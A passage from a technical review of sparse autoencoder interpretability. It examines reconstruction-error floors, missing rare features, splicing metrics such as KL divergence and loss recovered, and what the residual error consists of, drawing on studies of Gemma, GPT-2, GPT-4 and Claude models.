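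Halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times as wide with an exponent of −0.26, but about 34 million times as wide with an exponent of −0.04. No one could distinguish such a slow decline from a constant by training dictionaries of practical sizes. The experiment shows that noise in the activations would produce an apparent floor, but not that the activations contain noise, since anything else that a sparse dictionary learns very slowly would have the same effect.

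This is also why the constant in a fitted curve is weak evidence for a floor. Consider a curve for Gemma 2 9B that has no constant and instead adds two power laws, one of them with the exponent from the Gaussian experiment:

FVU = 0.252 × (width ÷ 16,384)^(−0.04) + 0.0587 × (width ÷ 16,384)^(−0.555)

This second curve stays within about 0.001 of the curve with the constant of 0.186 between 16 thousand and a million latents, so measurements would have to be extremely precise to tell them apart. But the second curve drops below 0.186 at about 35 million latents, reaches 0.16 at a billion and eventually goes to zero. The data in the measured range support the claim that the error falls very slowly from here, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it ever stops falling.

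There are signs of the same trouble in the GPT-4 results. Besides the formula in n and k, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for the lowest error achievable with a given amount of computing:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The constant is 0.09, about half of what the other formula gives for 32 or 128 active latents. The other formula would give 0.09 only with hundreds of thousands of active latents per token, but that formula holds only when k, the number of active latents, is small. Some disagreement is expected, because the two curves were fitted to different sets of dictionaries and those on the compute curve had not finished training. Still, a real floor should not differ by a factor of two depending on which curve one extrapolates.

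So far, theory doesn't give a floor for the reconstruction error. There is a proven lower bound on the total interference between features when they outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues argue that this bound doesn't explain the constant, because it applies to reading off feature values with a linear map, while a sparse autoencoder has a nonlinear encoder and its error is in reconstructing the activation, not the feature values.

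The curve also varies from layer to layer. Zaher and colleagues fitted scaling curves to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The error fell faster with width at some layers than at others, and they could partly predict the difference from the shape of the cloud of activations at each layer. But at most layers they compared only two widths. Two widths can't determine a power law plus a constant, which has three unknowns for a given k, so they could estimate the constant only at a few layers that had more dictionaries.

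To separate the causes, Zaher and colleagues also made 150 artificial datasets whose shape they could control. The number of dimensions along which the data varied locally determined how fast the error fell, and curvature determined how much error was left at the largest width they trained. They call this a "geometric wall". The evidence that shape matters is good, but "wall" is too strong. A dictionary approximates a curved surface with flat pieces, much as a polygon approximates a circle, and a polygon with more sides is always closer to the circle. As Shi and colleagues note, curvature means that a finer approximation needs more latents, which doesn't by itself imply an error that never goes away.

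A claim about a particular dictionary can be judged mainly by the FVU measured at that dictionary's width, even though the floor is uncertain. The floor matters more for claims about what future dictionaries could achieve, such as "the remaining error will disappear with scale" or "no dictionary can ever explain more than 81% of this layer". The evidence supports neither claim.

### Features too rare to learn

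A dictionary can have a very low FVU and still lack many rare features, because each one barely affects the FVU. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and this leaves an extra 10% of the variance unexplained on the tokens where the concept appears. The FVU rises by 0.1 × 10⁻⁹, or one part in ten billion. If ten million such concepts were missing, it would still rise by only 0.001. An explanation could therefore omit most of the specific concepts a model represents with almost no effect on the FVU.

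Templeton and colleagues looked for such gaps directly, using the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs when asked, but the researchers could find latents for only about 60% of them in the dictionary with 34 million latents.

They then examined groups of concepts whose frequency they could estimate, namely chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the training data, compared with the number of living latents in the dictionary. Results from dictionaries of different sizes fell on roughly the same curve once the researchers took the number of living latents into account. This gives a rule of thumb:

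living latents needed ≈ 1 ÷ frequency of the concept

A concept that appears once in a million tokens needs a dictionary with around a million live latents. One that appears once in a billion tokens needs around a billion, about 80 times the number of live latents in the largest of the three dictionaries.

Frequency matters so much because a latent lowers the training loss by the amount it helps on each token where it is active, multiplied by how often it is active. Training will therefore use a latent for a slightly finer distinction among common tokens before it uses one for a rare feature, such as a borough that is seldom mentioned. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data where the true features were known and some were much more frequent than others. The dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the features, almost all of them among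 the most frequent.

The boroughs test doesn't measure how much information the dictionary lost. As Templeton and colleagues acknowledge, a borough among the missing 40% may still be present in the reconstruction, through some combination of latents for London, local government and nearby places. A model's ability to name a borough also doesn't prove that it represents the borough as a single feature. But the test does show that a dictionary of this kind can't be treated as a complete list of what the model has learned, even for things that anyone could think to look up.

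Rare concepts also need a lot of training data. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens, in which a once-in-a-billion concept would appear about 40 times. If a latent needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the data must grow in proportion to the dictionary, which is faster than the n^0.65 they measured. They say their trend has to break at some point, for much the same reason. The standard test would also almost certainly count a latent that had learned a once-in-a-billion concept as dead, because it would have only about a 1% chance of becoming active in 10 million tokens.

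## Measuring how much behaviour survives when features replace activations

A low FVU does not guarantee that a dictionary preserves what the model relies on, so researchers also replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much its predictions change. The test is easy to run, but the same result can look excellent or poor depending on what it is compared with.

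### How splicing works

A researcher first runs the model on a sample of text and saves its prediction at every token. The researcher then runs the model on the same text again, but at one chosen layer replaces each activation x with the dictionary's reconstruction x̂. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher compares the new predictions with the saved ones. Adding the error e = x − x̂ back to x̂ would give exactly the original predictions, so any change is due to leaving e out.

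How much behaviour survives depends on where the dictionary's reconstruction is spliced in. Splicing it into the residual stream at every token forces all the information from earlier layers through the dictionary. If it replaces only an MLP's output, the rest of the stream bypasses the dictionary, so even a mediocre dictionary may have little effect on the model's behaviour.

The result also depends on how many tokens the researcher splices. Most tests splice all of them, so attention carries altered information from earlier tokens to later ones, and errors can build up along the text.

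### Scoring the change

The simplest score is the added cross-entropy. A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the loss is 2.0 normally and 2.2 with splicing, the added cross-entropy is 0.2, and the geometric mean of p has fallen by about 18%.

This score depends only on the probability the model gives the correct next token. Suppose that token is "tea", and the model gives it 30%, with 60% for "coffee" and 10% for "water". After splicing, "tea" still has 30%, but "coffee" has 10% and "water" has 60%. The added cross-entropy is zero, even though the model's top prediction has changed from "coffee" to "water".

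The KL divergence compares the whole predictions:

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ p̂)

Here p is the original probability of a token and p̂ is its probability with splicing. In the example, the formula gives about 0.90, which is a large change. KL divergence is better than cross-entropy for judging an explanation, because an explanation should also reproduce the model's mistakes, and cross-entropy can improve when a splice happens to remove one.

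### Loss recovered and its baseline

It is hard to tell whether an added cross-entropy of 0.2 is good. Many papers therefore report the loss recovered, which compares it with the damage from removing the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss)

The measured share of behaviour that survives depends on how one removes the activation. Suppose setting it to zero raises the loss to 12.0, and replacing it with the average activation raises the loss to 4.0.

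| Baseline | Ablated loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 12.0 | (12.0 − 2.2) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0) | 98% |
| Mean ablation | 4.0 | (4.0 − 2.2) ÷ (4.0 − 2.0) | 90% |

The dictionary and its predictions are the same in both rows. Zero ablation makes the dictionary look better because a residual stream of zeros is very unlike what the later layers normally receive, so the model predicts very badly. For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5. The average activation also contains no information about the particular text, but it is closer to the normal range, and the model can still favour common words.

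With the zero baseline, a dictionary could raise the loss from 2.0 to 3.0 and still score 90%. The correct token would then have, on average, little more than a third of its original probability.

According to Shi and colleagues, SAEBench uses zero ablation as its baseline, while Makelov and colleagues argue for mean ablation. Scores aren't comparable across baselines, or across different parts of a model, because each score is relative to the loss that ablating that part adds. If zeroing an MLP's output only raised the loss from 2.0 to 3.0, a feature replacement that added 0.2 to the loss would count as 80% recovered. So Bricken and colleagues' scores for a one-layer model's MLP can't be ranked against scores for the residual stream of a large model.

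### The compute of an equally good model

Gao and colleagues instead proposed estimating how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the spliced one. This requires a curve showing how the loss of similar models falls as compute increases. For example, if the original model had a loss of 2.0 and every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.2, a spliced model with a loss of 2.2 would match a model trained with a tenth of the original's compute.

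"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent dictionary. This recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures correctly describe the same result. The zero-ablation figure makes the damage look small because it compares it with the much greater damage from setting the activations to zero. The compute figure makes the damage look large because large models need a great deal of extra compute for a small further drop in loss. Compute is the more informative measure for understanding an advanced model, since that small drop includes whatever distinguishes the model from its weaker predecessors. However, the spliced GPT-4 may not have behaved like the smaller model, because two models with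 the same average loss can fail on quite different text.

### The dispute over "pathological" errors

Reconstructions can change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size do. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested this in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Gurnee measured the distance between each activation and its reconstruction, then replaced the activation with a random point at the same distance. The average KL divergence from the model's original predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions as with the random points, depending on the layer.

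Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors building up along the text did not explain it either, because the gap remained when Gurnee altered a single token. Gurnee called the errors "pathological". The finding was worrying because dictionary training minimises the size of the errors, and if it also concentrated them where they did the most harm, a lower FVU might not mean a better explanation.

But a random point is a lenient comparison. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If the later layers responded to only 50 of them, a random change would put about 7% of its squared length in those 50, and the rest would have no effect. An error that consists of missing content would probably put far more in those 50.

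Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that GPT-2's predictions are surprisingly robust to random changes in real activations. In their examples, the predictions hardly changed until they rotated an activation by about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that a network with superposition has to suppress interference, so a little noise spread over many features barely affects its output, while the same amount of change in a few features has a larger effect. They also found that a change in a uniformly random direction had much less effect than one that matched the mean and covariance of real activations.

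Their own comparison had a flaw, though. They moved an activation x towards another activation x′, which gives

x + t(x′ − x) = (1 − t)x + tx′

Setting t = 0.5 adds half of the new activation x′ and removes half of the original, so some of the effect comes from the removal, regardless of the direction of x′.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by moving x along the difference between two other activations, x₁ − x₂. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a combination of feature directions, and it need not include the original activation. They also built a version from pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

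They confirmed Gurnee's result for uniformly random changes, but most of the gap closed when they used the more realistic directions. At layer 6, these changes produced nearly the same average KL divergence as the reconstructions, across dictionaries with different L0s. Results at other layers varied considerably. Engels and colleagues later said that the effect disappears, which is slightly too strong given this variation. Heimersheim has since noted in the earlier report that the baseline problem may explain much of its result on sensitive directions.

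So there is little reason left to think that dictionaries make unusually harmful errors. Their errors still damage the predictions about as much as realistic changes of the same size, and more than random noise does. To support the claim that a dictionary's remaining error is "just noise", a researcher would need to splice in random noise of the same size and show that it does as much damage.

Experiments on GPT-2 suggest that a list of latents also leaves out how they occur together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compares real activations with artificial ones assembled from a dictionary's latents. The artificial activations behaved more like real ones when their latents were chosen to match the sparsity and cosine similarity found in real activations. Even then, they had less pronounced plateaus, which are surrounding regions where small perturbations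 barely change the model's later activations.

### Where variance and behaviour come apart

Among dictionaries of the same design and L0, reconstruction error is a good predictor of how much of the model's behaviour survives. Gao and colleagues found that as they widened such dictionaries, the KL divergence and the added cross-entropy both followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. The relationship differs between designs, and at the same reconstruction error, their TopK dictionaries damaged GPT-2's predictions less than other designs did.

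The relationship between explained variance and prediction quality may also change between models. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports that at a fixed sparsity, explained variance at middle layers can rise with model size while predictions made with the spliced-in reconstructions get worse. The log attributes this to the growing variance of the activations. This is weak evidence on its own, but a good reason not to compare models by explained variance alone.

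A clearer example in GPT-2 small closely resembles the earlier A/B example, where the model ignored its highest-variance direction. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) studied the activations before layer 10 in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. The direction of greatest variance there is almost exactly the direction of the huge activations at the first position of every text. At all later positions, they replaced the component along this direction with its value from an unrelated text. The average KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions they tested.

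A dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations preserved this direction anyway. When Braun and colleagues mapped its latents so that similar ones lay close together, they found a region of 593 latents that all pointed partly away from the direction. Another dictionary, trained to preserve the model's outputs and later activations, had only 2 latents in that region. Some of the 593 are individually interpretable, so they also carry other content, and together they make up less than 2% of the dictionary's roughly 33,000 live latents. The common description of them as 593 latents spent on a useless direction is therefore a slight overstatement.

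In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found the reverse case in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a small part of the variance has a large effect. They introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. To find the direction for "rugby" at a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change to the activation there would affect the final layer at the same and all later positions. They average this effect over a thousand texts, which gives a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian, and read off the direction that makes "rugby" more likely.

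They then asked the model to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split this internal representation of the concept into two parts. The first was the best approximation using 16 lens directions with positive weights, and the second was the remainder. The first part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

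To test the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model was going to answer "soccer", they replaced the soccer component of the activation with an equally large rugby component, and counted the swap as a success if "rugby" entered the model's top five answers. Swaps succeeded in 59% of trials when they used the small part, 5% when they used the large remainder, and 88% when they used the lens directions themselves. The remainder's small effect disappeared when the researchers stopped it from changing the relevant lens directions in later layers.

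The researchers scaled every swap to the same size, so the result measures each part's effect per unit of length. In the original representation, the small part is only about a quarter as long as the rest of the activation. The task also favours the small part, since the lens is designed to find directions that make the model say particular words. The rest of the activation clearly contributes too, because the model could still write fluently when the researchers suppressed the lens components. Shi and colleagues also note that they found no independent replication.

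Despite those limits, the result matters for completeness because a dictionary could in principle reconstruct 93% of a concept's representation and still lose the part that lets the model name the concept. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has shown whether real dictionaries do this. The study compared the lens directions with a dictionary's directions one at a time, and did not test how much of that small part survives in a full reconstruction.

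### Training a dictionary to preserve behaviour

If behaviour is what matters, one can train for it directly. Braun and colleagues call this end-to-end training. They splice the dictionary into the frozen model at every training step and minimise

KL divergence between original and spliced predictions + sparsity penalty

The loss has no term for reconstructing the activation. They also tried a second version, which adds the squared differences between the original and spliced activations at all later layers. They compared both with ordinary dictionaries for GPT-2 small, whose normal loss is 3.14. These are some of their results at layer 6:

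| Training target | L0 | Live latents | Added cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.14 |
| Activation | 43 | 21,000 | 0.23 |
| Outputs | 28 | 22,000 | 0.14 |
| Outputs and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.12 |

The end-to-end dictionary matched the better of the two ordinary dictionaries with fewer than half as many active latents per token (L0). At the same L0, between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions added less than 45% as much cross-entropy as ordinary dictionaries. Adding latents or training data did not noticeably improve the ordinary dictionaries.

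Training a dictionary only on outputs took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary one. A more serious problem is that such a dictionary can reproduce the model's output through a different computation. For example, it may write something into the activation that triggers a later computation the original model wasn't using. Something like this may have happened, because replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions changed the activations at every later layer much more than an ordinary dictionary did. At layer 6, the reconstructions were also only about 31% as long as the original activations on average, excluding the first position. The model can still work with these shorter vectors because later layers rescale their inputs.

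Two dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's outputs, from different random initializations, also learned quite different latents. Many sets of directions seem to preserve the outputs about equally well, so a successful splice cannot show that any particular set is the one the model uses.

Adding the later activations to the training target largely fixed these problems. At later layers, the errors were close to those of an ordinary dictionary, and different random starts gave similar latents. An automated test found the latents at least as interpretable as ordinary ones. These results make this the most convincing of the three options, although Braun and colleagues tested it on only two small models. Plain reconstruction also had the lowest error at layer 6 of GPT-2 when the dictionaries were spliced in there.

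Lee and Heimersheim also got a surprising result when they pushed activations along individual latents' directions. At an L0 of around 30, the output-only latents affected the outputs least, though one would expect end-to-end latents to affect them most. They suspect that the output-only directions are spread more evenly through the space and so behave more like random ones, but they caution that matching dictionaries by L0 may be unfair.

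A measure can also stop being useful once people optimise for it. Braun and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain more of the model's performance, so it is right to train for it. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but if a dictionary was optimised for a good splicing score, the score is no longer independent evidence for it. The dictionary then needs other tests, such as measuring its errors at later layers or its performance on a different kind of text.

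### Splicing several layers at once

All the scores so far come from splicing one layer while the rest of the model runs normally. An explanation of a whole model has to cover every layer, and good results for single layers don't guarantee a good result for all of them together.

The increase in loss from a single splice depends on the layer. In GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues' ordinary dictionaries, with 69 to 75 active latents per token, raised the loss by 0.02 at layer 2, 0.14 at layer 6 and 0.20 at layer 10. If these increases added up, splicing at these three of the model's twelve layers together would raise the loss by 0.36.

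The loss from splicing dictionaries into several layers may not equal the sum of the single-layer losses. If two dictionaries lose the same information, the second causes no further loss. On the other hand, the second dictionary now receives activations that the first has altered, which are unlike those it learned to reconstruct. The plateaus in GPT-2 also suggest that one small error may have almost no effect, but several together could push an activation off its plateau. Single-layer scores could then look good partly because the intact layers correct the error introduced by the splice.

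Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M, a small open model, that treated reconstruction errors as separate "error nodes" alongside the latents. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream, which amounts to replacing the stream with its reconstructions at several layers at once, severely disrupted the model. Anyone who claims that a set of dictionaries explains a whole model should therefore report how the model behaves with all of them in place at once.

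### Rare behaviour and averages

Rare failures barely affect an average splicing score, just as they barely affect the FVU. Suppose a behaviour involves one token in 100,000, and splicing raises the loss on that token by 10, which makes the correct token about 22,000 times less likely. The average loss would rise by 0.0001, and in the earlier example, the loss recovered relative to zero ablation would fall by a thousandth of a percentage point.

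In Gurnee's results, many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random change, but others did far more. The worst-affected tokens had no obvious pattern, and rare tokens were not generally worse than common ones, so it is hard to predict where a dictionary will fail. Because the damage can be so uneven, a median and a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, are more informative than a mean alone.

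Dictionaries with similar average scores can also differ in what they contain. Shi and colleagues report a comparison of dictionaries for models trained on board games, where researchers know the true state of the board. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents recovered more facts about the board than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes were indistinguishable on the usual scores.

The standard test is also limited because it scores predictions on a fixed text. After each prediction, the model sees the next word of that text, even if it would have chosen a different one. When a model writes its own answer, one changed word can alter everything that follows. If splicing changes the first word of a reply from "No" to "Yes", the standard test counts one bad token, but a user would get a completely different answer. To check whether a dictionary preserves a particular behaviour, such as refusing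 dangerous requests, researchers have to splice it in on prompts that should produce the behaviour, let the model write full replies, and count how often the behaviour still occurs.

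## What the reconstruction error contains

Splicing measures how much damage results from leaving out the reconstruction error, also called dark matter, but it doesn't show what the error consists of. Claims that the error doesn't matter, or that a larger dictionary will remove it, are guesses about its contents. The error could consist of ordinary features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, signals active on too many tokens for a sparse dictionary to represent efficiently, curved features that don't fit on a single direction, or features spread over several layers. It could also come from an encoder that picks the wrong latents, or it could be noise. These possibilities lead to different predictions, so researchers can partly tell them apart.

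### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied the error in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and in Llama 3.1 8B, using Llama Scope. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the start of each passage, which left about 247,000 activations. For each dictionary, they fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

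The first regression predicts one number, the squared length of the error:

‖e‖² ≈ a · x + constant

The activation alone is enough to predict roughly how badly the dictionary will reconstruct it. The reported R² (the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for) was 0.70 to 0.95, although it was lower in the first few and last few layers. The activation's length, the number of active latents, the model's loss and the token's identity were all much worse predictors, except that token identity did better than the activation in the first few layers.

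The second regression predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix B:

e ≈ Bx + constant

Here R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for dictionaries with more latents or more active latents. Shi and colleagues point out that this figure is an average over coordinates, which weights them equally regardless of their variance. If an error had one unpredictable coordinate with a variance of 99 and one perfectly predictable coordinate with a variance of 1, the average R² would be 0.5, but the prediction would account for only 1% of the variance. The usual summary that about half of the error is linearly predictable is therefore only approximate.

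It is surprising that a single matrix can predict so much of the error, because training pushes the dictionary to remove all the error it can, and what remains might be expected to look random. There seem to be whole groups of directions that the dictionary mostly fails to represent. The matrix is not just undoing shrinkage, because then the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two would be close to 1, and Engels and colleagues found that it was about 0.5.

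### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits every activation into three parts:

x = x̂ + linear error + nonlinear error

The linear error is the regression's prediction, and the nonlinear error is whatever the regression misses.

Two small cases show what might end up in the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. In the earlier example with coordinates A and B, the dictionary that contained only direction A turned (a, b) into (a, 0). Its error is (0, b), which a matrix can compute exactly from the activation, so all of it is linear. A second dictionary has the right direction but uses a JumpReLU threshold of 2.1. When the feature has a value of 1.5, the latent is zero and the error is 1.5. At a value of 3, the error is zero. No straight line fits an error that rises up to the threshold and then drops to zero, so part of it is nonlinear.

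Engels and colleagues build their account on this difference. They suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus some dense content that a sparse dictionary can't learn. The error then contains missing features, dense content and mistakes the dictionary introduces in the features it has. They expect missing features to fall mainly in the linear part of the error and the dictionary's mistakes mainly in the nonlinear part.

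This would explain why, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided that L0 was fixed. For the larger model, at an L0 of about 60, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were about equal in a dictionary with 16 thousand latents. The total FVU was about 0.31, so each part accounted for roughly 0.15. With a million latents, the total fell to 0.22. If the nonlinear part stayed at 0.15, the linear part fell to about 0.07, and the nonlinear part made up about 70% of the error.

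On this account, a wider dictionary has latents for more features, so the linear part of the error contains fewer missing features. But the encoder still activates about 60 latents on every token and gets their values slightly wrong, so it introduces about as much error as before. The nonlinear part shrank when more latents were active. As the dictionary widened, it stayed mostly constant on individual tokens as well as on average.

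Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error stayed constant as dictionary width increased at two middle layers. At the four other layers they examined in this way, it fell somewhat with width, although there were few dictionaries to compare. Extending the constancy result to much larger dictionaries is an extrapolation.

### How the two parts differ

If the linear part of the error holds more unlearned features than the nonlinear part, it should behave more like a sum of features. One test again uses the squared length, which should be easy to predict linearly for a vector made of sparse and nearly perpendicular features. For example, suppose two perpendicular features are each either on or off, with values of 3 and 2 when they are on. The vector's dot product with (3, 2) then always equals its squared length: 13 when both are on, 9 when only the first is on and 4 when only the second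 is. Across 329 dictionaries, linear predictions of squared length were almost perfect for the activations themselves, and noticeably less accurate for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

Engels and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on each part of the error from the 16-thousand-latent dictionary. The new dictionary for the linear part reached an FVU of 0.54, against 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Both dictionaries also did badly compared with the original, which had an FVU of only about 0.31 on the activations. If the linear error consisted mostly of ordinary features that the original dictionary had no latents for, a new dictionary should have reconstructed it much better.

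Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's behaviour, and the distinction between them hardly matters. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the spliced reconstruction, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would suggest.

### What "linear" does not mean

The nonlinear error measures how far the dictionary's output x̂ is from any linear function of its input x. Since e = x − x̂, and a matrix can predict x from x perfectly, whatever the regression misses in e, it also misses in x̂, with the sign reversed. A dictionary that always returned zero would therefore have no nonlinear error. The names do not imply that linear error consists of linear features and nonlinear error of nonlinear ones.

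A curved feature can also end up in the linear error. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle and the dictionary misses the circle completely, a matrix can recover the missing part by projecting the activation onto the circle's plane.

Missing linear features can also produce nonlinear error if they overlap enough. Engels and colleagues made artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated a dictionary by hiding some of the directions. They added no noise, so missing features were the only source of error. The method still measured nonlinear error, and measured the most when an intermediate number of directions was hidden. One would expect this because a matrix can't cleanly separate hidden features from visible ones when they share the same dimensions, and there is nothing to separate when all or none of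 the features are hidden.

They got better results from a more realistic simulation, in which a real dictionary's reconstructions stood in for activations. They hid some of its latents and added random noise, either to the activation or to the reconstruction, and compared the amount of noise with two estimates. One was the dense content, meaning the linear error that would be left over in a very wide dictionary. The other was the introduced error, which they estimated from the nonlinear part. The correlations were as follows:

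| Where they added noise | Estimated dense content | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Reconstruction | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method works when features overlap as a dictionary's latents do, but fails when they are random directions. Nobody knows which case a real model's missing features resemble more. The first row also shows that random noise in the activations appears as linear error, so linear predictability cannot show that an error consists of interpretable features.

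### Features the dictionary has not learned

Missing features are the most hopeful explanation because they have a known remedy. If they make up much of the error, it should shrink when a dictionary has more latents, or when the same number of latents covers a narrower range of material. The linear error shrinks as dictionaries get wider, which fits the first prediction, and the missing London boroughs fit it too.

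O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested the second in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using only medical text (50 million tokens from about 195,000 exam questions and similar items), and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries, which are trained on general text. The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity and preserved more of the model's predictions. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while the examples of Gemma Scope latents active on the same text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

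A matrix could also predict less of the specialised dictionary's error, which suggests that some of the linear error in a general dictionary consists of features that a dictionary can learn. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. The total error was smaller, but their nonlinear FVU, which is a share of the activation's variance rather than of the error, was higher than Gemma Scope's. Specialising reduced the linear error but seems to have slightly worsened, or at least not helped, the nonlinear error.

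A general dictionary is also at a disadvantage on exam questions. The researchers put all their text into a uniform format, so a dictionary could gain by learning that format without learning any medicine. They tested only one domain and one layer, and their conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain needs goes well beyond the evidence. The study does support training a dictionary on a single field when someone only needs to explain a model's behaviour in that field, since that dictionary will probably leave less out than a general one.

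### Signals that are active on most tokens

Sparse dictionaries are trained to use few latents at a time, so each latent counts against sparsity whenever it is active. A latent that is active on every token counts as much as a thousand latents that are each active on one token in a thousand. If a model keeps track of something all the time, such as its position in the text, training therefore discourages the dictionary from representing it well. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025), a master's thesis, suggests that the directions that dictionaries persistently fail to capture contain such dense features.

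Trained dictionaries contain some dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on more than half. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that their cause lies in the activations. Many researchers had suspected a fault of training, and some had added penalties to get rid of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, set the activations to zero along the directions spanned by its dense latents, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. If training itself caused dense latents, new ones should have appeared, but almost none did. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new dictionary had dense latents as before. The results were the same with 16 and 32 thousand latents.

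Dense latents mostly come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that goes both ways along a line. Sun and colleagues identified what several groups of dense latents do:

- Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some, in the last layers, make the next token more likely to begin with a particular letter. These account for 20% of the dense latents at layer 25.
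- Some lie along directions that barely affect which token comes next but help to control how spread out the model's prediction is. Ablating one such pair made the predictions more certain, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers froze the step that rescales the activation.
- Some seem to stand for whatever the current text is about. In one text a pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another between healthcare and a press conference.

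The latents in the last group are hard to describe in a fixed way. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked another language model which side of the pair the new text resembled. The second model answered "unclear" 2 to 5% of the time when it had examples from the same text for comparison, and 53 to 80% of the time when the examples came from other texts. The researchers could not rule out that these latents have a general meaning too abstract for anyone to recognise.

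The study explained less than half of the dense latents, mostly in one model, and suggests that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. These latents are in the dictionary, so the signals they carry are at least partly in the reconstruction x̂. The study shows that activations contain dense signals, but it doesn't measure how many others the dictionary left in the error.

A dense signal can also increase the error indirectly, by using latents that could have represented something else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this effect. In some models, a single direction accounts for almost all the variance. Dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. (In the other models, with 64 active latents, this figure was as low as 12%.) When the dominant direction bypassed the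 dictionary, the remaining error fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models.

### Curved and multi-dimensional features

Some features span more than one direction. Engels's thesis reports that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and that these circles causally affect what the models do. Shi and colleagues cite a study of a counting task in which a model represents the number of characters along a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar shapes for ages, temperatures, years and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually.

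A curved feature does not have to leave any error. A circle lies in a plane, and three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reconstruct every point on it, with at most two latents active at once. The trouble starts when the dictionary can spare only one active latent for the circle. It then needs many directions, and every point that falls between two of them comes out slightly wrong. Seven evenly spaced directions leave about 6% of the circle's variance unexplained, and fourteen leave about 2%. (Seven would be perfect for the days of the week if the model never represented anything in between.)

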